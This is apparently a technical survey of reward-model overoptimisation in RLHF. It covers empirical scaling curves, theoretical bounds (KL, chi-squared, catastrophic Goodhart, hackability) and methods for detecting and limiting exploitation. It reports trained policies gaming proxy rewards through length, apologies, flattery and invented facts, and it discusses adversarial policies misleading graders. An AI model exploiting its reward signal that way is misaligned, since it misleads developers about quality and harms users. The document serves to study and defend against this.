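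Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right at the very start of a run, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

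### KL divergence as a yardstick

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n assumes that no answer turns up twice among the samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula in general gives only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can move at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from it, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the earlier warranty example, which has three possible answers, best-of-16 is 1.29 nats from the reference policy, while the formula gives 1.84.

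For long answers, the formula's error is negligible. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be far too high for multiple-choice questions or one-word answers. A study that relied on it there would plot its best-of-n curve too far to the right.

Comparing optimisation methods at equal KL divergence can be misleading, and a KL limit that worked for one method is a poor guide for another. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaks and then falls at a much higher KL in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number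 of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy reward model, true quality peaks at a higher level and after more optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, α barely changed with the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

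Training the reward model on more comparisons also helps, once there are more than about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data did no better than making one. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

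In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used larger models to find how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that a proxy could reach grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, which rises very slowly, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

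For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), so the exact form of its trend is uncertain. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Growth in direct proportion to M fitted badly in every case. The trend also held with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted answers from one unchanging policy. Their experiments therefore extend the best-of-n half of the original work and do not show whether trained policies follow the same rule.

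The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They thought a larger policy would exploit the reward model faster, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for their 6-billion-parameter policy as for their 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far less capable than current models.

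Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off either. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Before a run, a developer would like to predict the peak from the reward model's test results. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak support for this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters is how accurately the proxy scores the highest-quality answers, which overall measures of error don't capture. This makes sense because a strongly optimised policy puts most of its probability on answers that the proxy ranks near the top.

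### The same pattern with other methods and media

Quality also rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each with seven strengths of KL penalty and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

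The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either formula.

The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined less and, with IPO, hardly at all. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models did better in both studies.

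Several 2026 experiments found the pattern when a language model scores answers against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, to provide the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on separate benchmarks. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is why developers rarely train against such a judge directly.

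On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240. The fall was much steeper on the scientific benchmark, from 67.5% to about 46%. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also peaked and then declined on both benchmarks.

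In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met at each checkpoint, and asked three frontier models from different developers whether the answer really met them. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini as judge, all three models rejected the judge's decision on 39% of these criteria at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end. Policy size again made little difference, as policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase as the main 7-billion one. With a stronger training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

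The same pattern appears in image generation. Flow-matching models generate an image by turning random noise into a picture over many small steps. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two of these models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on tasks such as rendering legible text. When they used an existing version of GRPO for such models, the proxy score kept rising while a gold score fell continuously. The images lost detail and variety and matched their prompts less well. Part of the problem was specific to this setting, because clipping rarely restrained the updates that made high-scoring images more likely.

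Optimisation can also change the prompt instead of the weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system in which an automatic optimiser kept revising the instructions given to a language model. One revision raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this case to compare optimisation through weights, selection and prompts, and adds that the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. This is a clear case of exploitation, but we can't tell from a single before-and-after comparison whether prompt optimisation follows the same curve.

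### When quality levels off or falls at once

A flawed proxy can produce curves other than a hump. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly and optimisation does no harm. Wahi reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. The shape depends on which answers the proxy overrates and how soon optimisation reaches them.

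Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with a mild KL penalty, against proxies built on the same two model families. The proxy reward rose throughout, but the gold reward plateaued, falling by no more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. They measured wasted effort as 1 minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. By the end of training, wasted effort ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. In separate best-of-64 tests, it fell from 0.42 to 0.17 as the proxies' training data grew from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000.

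A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. After training against the Qwen proxy, which gave higher scores to confident details, the policies made up an answer 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% to 95%. Training against the Llama proxy had the opposite effect, making policies explain how to look up the answers to ordinary factual questions instead of giving them. One of these policies answered 35% of the questions correctly before training and 2% after. The gold reward was measured on a different, more general set of prompts, and its plateau did not reveal either change.

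*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something closer to an immediate fall in true quality, in a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. That test set is small, but the final model also did worse than the original on a larger set of 320 questions. It got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only 4 of the original's errors.

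The policy had done serious damage by step 45, and the logged KL divergence of 0.007 may understate how far it had moved. Many training programs report KL per token instead of per answer. If this one did, the KL for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. Anyone comparing a run with published curves has to check which figure the software reports.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also trained on human comparisons, and it has errors of its own. In the sponge riddle, for example, the answer the proxy scored highest at n = 30,000 was a sentence about potholes. The gold model gave that sentence 0.55, but gave the correct answer, "A sponge", only 0.48.

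The proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it can pick up these errors too. If both models overrate a confident tone, a policy that becomes more confident will appear to improve on both curves. The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but they don't detect damage caused by the gold model's departure from human intentions. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their gold curves therefore probably overstate the policy's quality, although a gold model could in principle err in the other direction and penalise a harmless change in style.

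Using several graders helps only if their errors differ. In the rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two gold models, which picked the same answer in 91% of test pairs. But both models come from the same series of reward models, so some of that agreement could reflect shared training. Language-model judges from two other families agreed with the averaged gold score on 85% to 87% of pairs. In the same experiments, reward models scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did, even after training on identical data. It is therefore safer to choose a gold model from a different family than both the policy and the proxy.

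Yang and colleagues correctly point out that a constant bias can't explain a falling gold curve. If a judge scores every answer five points too low, the curve moves down five points and keeps its shape. But few biases are that simple. A judge biased against long answers will give a policy lower and lower scores as its answers grow, whether or not they are getting worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error could mimic overoptimisation, but their other evidence counts against it, since the policy's late answers had become repetitive and template-like.

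Mahmoud and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of a shared blind spot. When they trained with the stronger judge, its scores and those of the three frontier models rose together, as they would if the model were improving. But all of these judges used the same rubrics, and strong judges given no rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

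Another approach is to plant a known flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and adds biases that the researchers chose. They then know exactly what a policy would have to exploit and can see when it starts. This removes doubt about whether exploitation has occurred, but only for the flaws they planted.

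## What can be proved about a run with a fixed reward model

Unlike a gold-model experiment, which shows what happened in particular runs, a proof covers every run that meets its assumptions. Its practical value therefore depends on how closely real training meets those assumptions.

### What fixing the reward model guarantees

A fixed reward model gives the whole run one objective with a defined optimum, the KL-regularised solution. It also makes mean scores on the same prompts comparable between checkpoints.

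The reward model's errors are fixed too. Write r̂ for the proxy reward, r for the true reward and e = r̂ − r for the error. Then, between any two checkpoints,

change in mean true reward = change in mean proxy reward − change in mean error

Training can change the mean error only by changing which answers the policy gives. Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the scores, but it is the same at both checkpoints, so it cancels out of the change in mean error.

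For the exact KL-regularised solutions, we can also say when true reward starts to fall. The derivative of mean true reward with respect to 1/β equals the covariance between proxy and true reward over the current policy's answers. As β decreases, true reward therefore rises while answers with higher scores tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. In the warranty example, the covariance is 0.12 for the reference policy, 0.01 at β = 4 and −0.25 at β = 2, so true reward peaks at a β just below 4. A developer could estimate the covariance by having people rate a sample of the current policy's answers. Ratings of the reference policy's answers show only whether true reward rises or falls at first.

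### Why accuracy on the training data does not carry over

A reward model's test accuracy is an average over answers that came mostly from the reference policy. Answers that the reference policy rarely gives barely affect this average, even if their scores are very wrong, and optimisation can make those answers common.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. A reward model that can't represent human judgement exactly will be wrong on some answers, and fitting it to the reference policy's answers makes it most accurate on those. Once training has moved the policy away from the reference policy, different reward model parameters would fit the policy's answers better. We can't tell from this argument how much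 quality is lost.

We can limit the cost with a short derivation. Let w = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The mean error under the new policy is then a weighted average over the reference policy's answers:

E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root-mean-square values:

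|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²]

The second factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, which we can call ε. The first factor depends only on how the policy has moved. The chi-squared divergence is χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²], and because w averages 1 under the reference policy, this equals E_ref[w²] − 1. Therefore

|E_π[e]| ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

With a root-mean-square error of 0.2 and a chi-squared divergence of 24, the mean error can reach 0.2 × √25 = 1.0. For example, suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one answer, which it scores 1.0 too high and which the reference policy gives one time in 25. Its root-mean-square error is √(1/25) = 0.2. A policy that always gives that answer has a chi-squared divergence of 24 and a mean error of 1.0.

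Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this bound for differences between the scores of two answers, because comparisons provide information only about those differences. They define chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½, so the 24 in this example would be 12 in their paper.

KL divergence is a poor substitute for chi-squared in this bound. A policy that always gives the one-in-25 answer has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the reference policy. A policy that gives a one-in-a-million answer 10% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. If the error on the reference policy's answers is 0.2, the bound then allows a mean error of 20.

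A bound that uses KL needs a limit on the size of individual errors. Wahi shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, the mean error can change by at most M√(KL/2). This bound doesn't help beyond 2 nats, because the mean error can't change by more than M in any case. KL alone also doesn't determine the mean error. In Wahi's example with three equally likely answers, one of which the proxy overrates by 1, a policy with a KL of 0.28 nats has a mean error of 0.15, while one with a KL of only 0.013 nats has a mean error of 0.40.

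### Low error with high regret

Regret is the difference between the true reward of the best available policy and that of the trained policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. The problem remains even when the policy is regularised, as in RLHF.

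A small example shows why both statements hold. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores at 1.1. If the reference policy gives that answer one time in 10,000, the root-mean-square error is only 0.011. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the worthless answer, and regret is 1, the highest possible.

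To rule this out, the error has to be tiny. The reward model can misjudge an answer with reference probability p by up to ε/√p, which is 100ε for a one-in-10,000 answer. Regret can be at most twice the largest such error, because the model may overrate the chosen answer and underrate the best one. If no answer is rarer than one in 10,000, an ε of 0.0005 therefore keeps regret below 0.1. Most of the answers a language model could give are far rarer than that, so no achievable test error provides this kind of guarantee.

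These results show that harmful reward models with low error exist, but not how often fitting a model to human comparisons produces one.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent such outcomes by discouraging rare answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

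Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's answers score above t, which is a heavy tail. A policy can raise its mean score by about 10 by giving such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaving like the reference policy. With t = 1,000, this raises their probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the fraction above t were e^(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

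With heavy tails, some policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and no penalty coefficient rules it out. If the true reward is light-tailed, that policy is no better than the reference policy, because nearly all its answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. A reward model with bounded scores would prevent the problem.

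Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. The result depends on independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. Errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough. In their counterexample, only answers of middling quality have noisy scores. The highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strict selection on the score yields answers of average quality.

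Heavy-tailed errors can turn the gain into a loss. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring cases. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak.

### Chi-squared in place of KL

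Huang and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared divergence directly, because it controls how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to the trained policy. Their algorithm, χPO, penalises chi-squared and KL divergence together by changing one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref).

The two penalties differ most on answers with very high scores. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised solution can make an answer up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as before. With the combined penalty, an answer can become at most about 11 times as likely.

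One of their constructions shows the effect. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, two unusual answers 0.5% of the time each, and a useless answer otherwise. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one unusual answer is worth 1, and the other two answers are worth 0. The comparisons happen to include neither unusual answer, so the reward model has to guess, and it gives the 1 to the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the two penalties lead to very different policies:

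| Policy | Safe answer | Overrated answer | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

Doubling β to 0.2 improves the KL result to 0.42, so the choice of β explains part of the difference. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β for each method, DPO approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially more slowly as the data grows.

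Their main theorem shows that the trained policy falls short of any other policy we might have wanted by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for that other policy. If C is four times as large, keeping the same bound takes four times as many comparisons. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even if the policy we want is well covered.

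The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared answers come from the reference policy, that rewards are bounded and that the trained model can represent the optimal regularised policy. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance on kinds of answers the data barely cover. In the example, χPO chooses the safe answer because nothing in the data could have identified the better one.

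### When two rewards can never conflict

All of these results concern ways to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. It would be better if raising an imperfect proxy never lowered the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when that is possible. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

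"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean each room. It may reward two results equally when one is better, but it never gives the worse one a higher reward.

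This stops being true if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the second proxy and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that every probability can vary a little independently, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's mean reward is linear in how often it takes each action, and unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

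Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore be hackable. Suppose a proxy scores the vague, correct and invented warranty answers 0, 1 and −1, which is the same order as their true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. A policy that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the invented one 40% has a mean proxy reward of 0.2, which is higher than the 0 for always being vague, but its mean true reward is −0.2, which is lower. Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't avoid the problem, because the policies within any given limit still contain an open set.

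Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a run, there is another reward function that is unhackable against the first without being constant or equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on one line, for instance if they differ only in how often they choose each of the same two answers. The theorem doesn't help a developer find such a reward function or check whether the one in use qualifies.

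The definition is also very strict, because it counts a reversal of any size, even between policies that training would never reach. A proxy can be hackable only because it fails to reward some excellent behaviour, which is much less worrying than rewarding bad behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker property that is closer to what developers need. Its corrected proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, the reference policy and the proxy's own optimum, so optimising it fully does not leave the policy worse than it started.

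### Four ways a fixed proxy fails

The theorems show how much can go wrong, but a developer also needs to know what kind of error is responsible. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues relate each of them to reward models:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also selects for lucky errors. If scores contain as much random noise as real variation in quality, an answer that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better.
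- Extremal: optimisation moves the policy outside the range where the score tracked quality. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.
- Causal: the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
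- Adversarial: an agent with different goals manipulates the measure. A capable policy could work out how it is being graded and write text designed to mislead the reward model.

Length appears in two of these examples, so we cannot identify the mechanism just by seeing answers grow longer. The mechanisms need different remedies: comparisons that include very long answers would address the extremal case, while the causal case would require labellers to compare padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

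Regressional error with independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain overoptimisation, because true reward still rises under it, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true reward in their experiments mainly to extremal failures. In 2022, they thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures and warned that their curves might not hold once models became capable of them. Current models are far more capable than those they tested.

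### Do the worst cases describe real runs?

A developer might reply that these theorems describe worst cases and that real runs usually go much better. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had so far usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

The size of the bounds supports this reply. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound multiplies the reward model's error by √(1 + χ²), which is always at least e^(KL/2), so at 20 nats the factor is at least 22,000. An error of 0.2 would then allow a mean error of at least 4,400. In the gold-model experiments, true quality typically peaked and then declined gradually, and in some runs it levelled off. A policy would reach the bound only by favouring exactly the answers with the largest errors. Training favours answers with high scores, which is related but much less extreme.

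Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, which suggests a light tail. The other model's scores for random text were also roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for Starling, though a stronger search might have found worse sequences.

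However, light tails don't explain why RLHF works. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimisation would not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not. If errors do depend on quality, checking the distribution of scores can rule out the most extreme failure but not the ordinary decline in quality.

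## Detecting and limiting exploitation of a fixed reward model

Developers have to measure whether a particular run is going wrong, because a theorem can't establish it. Much of this work belongs before the first training step. The reward model's flaws already exist and can be found then, and a grader is independent only if training has not yet used it.

### Probing the reward model before the run

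*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this pattern, and the run collapsed. A simple test could have exposed the flaw beforehand by adding an apology to each of a few hundred ordinary answers and checking whether the scores rose.

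The same method works for any bias that changes an answer's form but not its content. Padding each answer with sentences that repeat what it already says tests for a length bias.

Putting the same text under headings, turning it into bullet points or adding emojis tests for a style bias. Huang, Xia and colleagues list length, formatting, emojis and particular short phrases among the patterns that policies exploit.

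Flattery needs a different test, because agreeing with a user is often correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper on flattery in trained policies, treats a prompt as possibly conveying a stance, which may be true or false, and a probe can use both cases. Suppose the reward model adds c points for being correct and f points for agreeing with the user. When the user is right, the agreeing answer should score c + f points higher than the disagreeing one. When the user is wrong, the correcting answer should score c − f points higher than the agreeing one. If the measured differences are 1.5 and 0.5, then c is 1.0 and f is 0.5. If f is larger than c, the reward model scores agreement higher even when the user is wrong.

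How much a bias in the reward model matters depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In the exact KL-regularised solution, a bias of b points multiplies the odds of the favoured version of an answer by e^(b/β). Suppose apologies earn an unjustified 0.5 points and the reference policy apologises in 1% of its answers. The trained policy would apologise in 2.7% of its answers with β = 0.5, and in 60% with β = 0.1. The bias should therefore be compared with β, because a bias that is small relative to the overall spread of scores can still strongly affect the trained policy's behaviour.

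Probes only find biases that somebody thought to test for. Developers can find others with a best-of-n search, by generating a thousand answers to each of a hundred prompts and reading the ones that score highest. This takes far less compute than a training run. It won't reveal every bias, because reinforcement learning can move much further from the reference policy than best-of-n does.

### Setting a KL budget and reserving a grader

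A KL budget limits how far the policy may move before someone has to justify continuing. This is useful because the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. The most direct way to choose the budget is to run a small pilot without a limit, measure quality at intervals, and set the budget at or slightly below the KL divergence where quality peaked.

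The budget applies only to the reward model and training method used in the pilot. Huang, Xia and colleagues compared a fixed reward model with one they updated during training. The policies trained with the updated model moved further from the reference policy and still did better on chat benchmarks. A limit borrowed from another project also has to be in the same units, per token or per answer.

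The independent grader can be a group of people, a program or a language model from a different family. The evaluation needs enough questions to detect a modest decline. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. Sampling error explains the change, since the standard error for a policy that gets half the questions right is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

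Developers need two sets of questions, one for deciding when to stop the run and one for auditing it. Using the first set to decide when to stop makes it part of the selection process, so the audit needs different questions and graders that have had no influence on the run. Writing down in advance which results will stop the run also helps, because a rising reward curve makes it tempting to explain away a bad result.

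### What to watch during the run

Training already computes the proxy reward at every step, so recording it takes no extra computation. The other measurements can be less frequent, but early ones matter because quality sometimes peaks a small fraction of the way through the first pass over the data.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Score answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint | A sudden jump, or a rise without any gain in independent score |
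| Independent score | Grade a few hundred of those answers | A fall that persists over several checkpoints |
| KL divergence | Compare with the original reference policy, per answer | A spike, or steady growth while quality stays flat |
| Answer length | Record the mean and the longest few per cent | Steady growth or abrupt shrinkage |
| Diversity | Count distinct answers per prompt and record the spread of their scores | Repeated openings, or whole groups with identical scores |
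| Samples | Read the highest-scoring answers, and those on which the two graders disagree most | The same phrase or trick in answers to unrelated prompts |

The clearest sign of exploitation is a proxy reward that rises between checkpoints while the independent score falls. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends first checking the reward's separate components and the policy's behaviour. Wahi points out that this sign doesn't always appear, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy without changing task quality. A flat independent score during a long rise in reward therefore also deserves investigation.

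Answer length is easy to monitor and often a sign of exploitation. In one of Huang, Xia and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave answers 47% longer after training against a fixed reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%. Its score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 6.4 to 6.3. The policy had probably improved, but by much less than the raw win rate suggested.

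A sudden drop in length can be just as serious. *LEGO-RL* (2026) documents the collapse of a coding agent, a language model that works on software by running commands over several turns. Between steps 17 and 25, the average attempt shrank from nine turns to one because the agent had stopped using its tools and was writing commands as ordinary text, where they had no effect. Over the 29 recorded steps, training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Setup failures affected at most 1.6% of attempts between steps 17 and 28, so broken infrastructure was not the cause. By the end, nearly every group contained only failures, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

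The policy's internal activations may also help detect exploitation. Huang, Xia and colleagues sorted answers to 100 prompts by hand into exploitative and normal groups, then compared the policy's last-layer activations for them. Average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. A detector trained on such examples could flag suspicious answers with little computation. However, it would learn from exploits that people had already recognised. It would also need regular checks, because the activations for the same answer changed considerably during training.

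When a warning sign appears, it is sensible to pause the run, grade a larger sample and read the answers. If these checks confirm that answer quality has declined, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint. Resuming with the same reward model and settings will probably lead to the same exploit, so the developer has to change at least one of them first.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best independent score and ending the run once later checkpoints are clearly worse. It requires storing and grading checkpoints, but no change to the reward model or the training algorithm.

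In Yang and colleagues' medical run, for example, quality peaked around step 240 of 600. A rule that stopped training after 60 steps without a new best would have ended the run around step 300, saving half the steps. Real curves are noisier than this, so a rule that allows too few steps without improvement may stop training at a temporary dip.

Noise also inflates the chosen checkpoint's score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The developer should therefore report the result from the audit questions, which were not used to choose the checkpoint.

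Early stopping can't make the policy better than its best checkpoint. It also does nothing about harm that the independent grader misses or that is already present at that checkpoint. If the policy has begun inventing sources while becoming more helpful overall, developers may still keep it because its average score has risen.

### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same answer. Coste and colleagues, and Eisenstein and colleagues, studied this approach in 2023. The simplest method is to take the mean of the scores, while more cautious versions use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ.

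The warranty example shows what these rules can achieve. Three reward models score the vague answer 0 and the correct answer 1, but give different scores to the invented answer, whose true reward is −2. The table gives the mean true reward of the exact solution at β = 1, compared with 0.27 for the reference policy.

| Score used for training | Models disagree (4, 0.5, −1) | Models share the error (4, 3.5, 3) |
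|---|---|---|
| First model only | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mean of the three | 0.48 | 0.07 |
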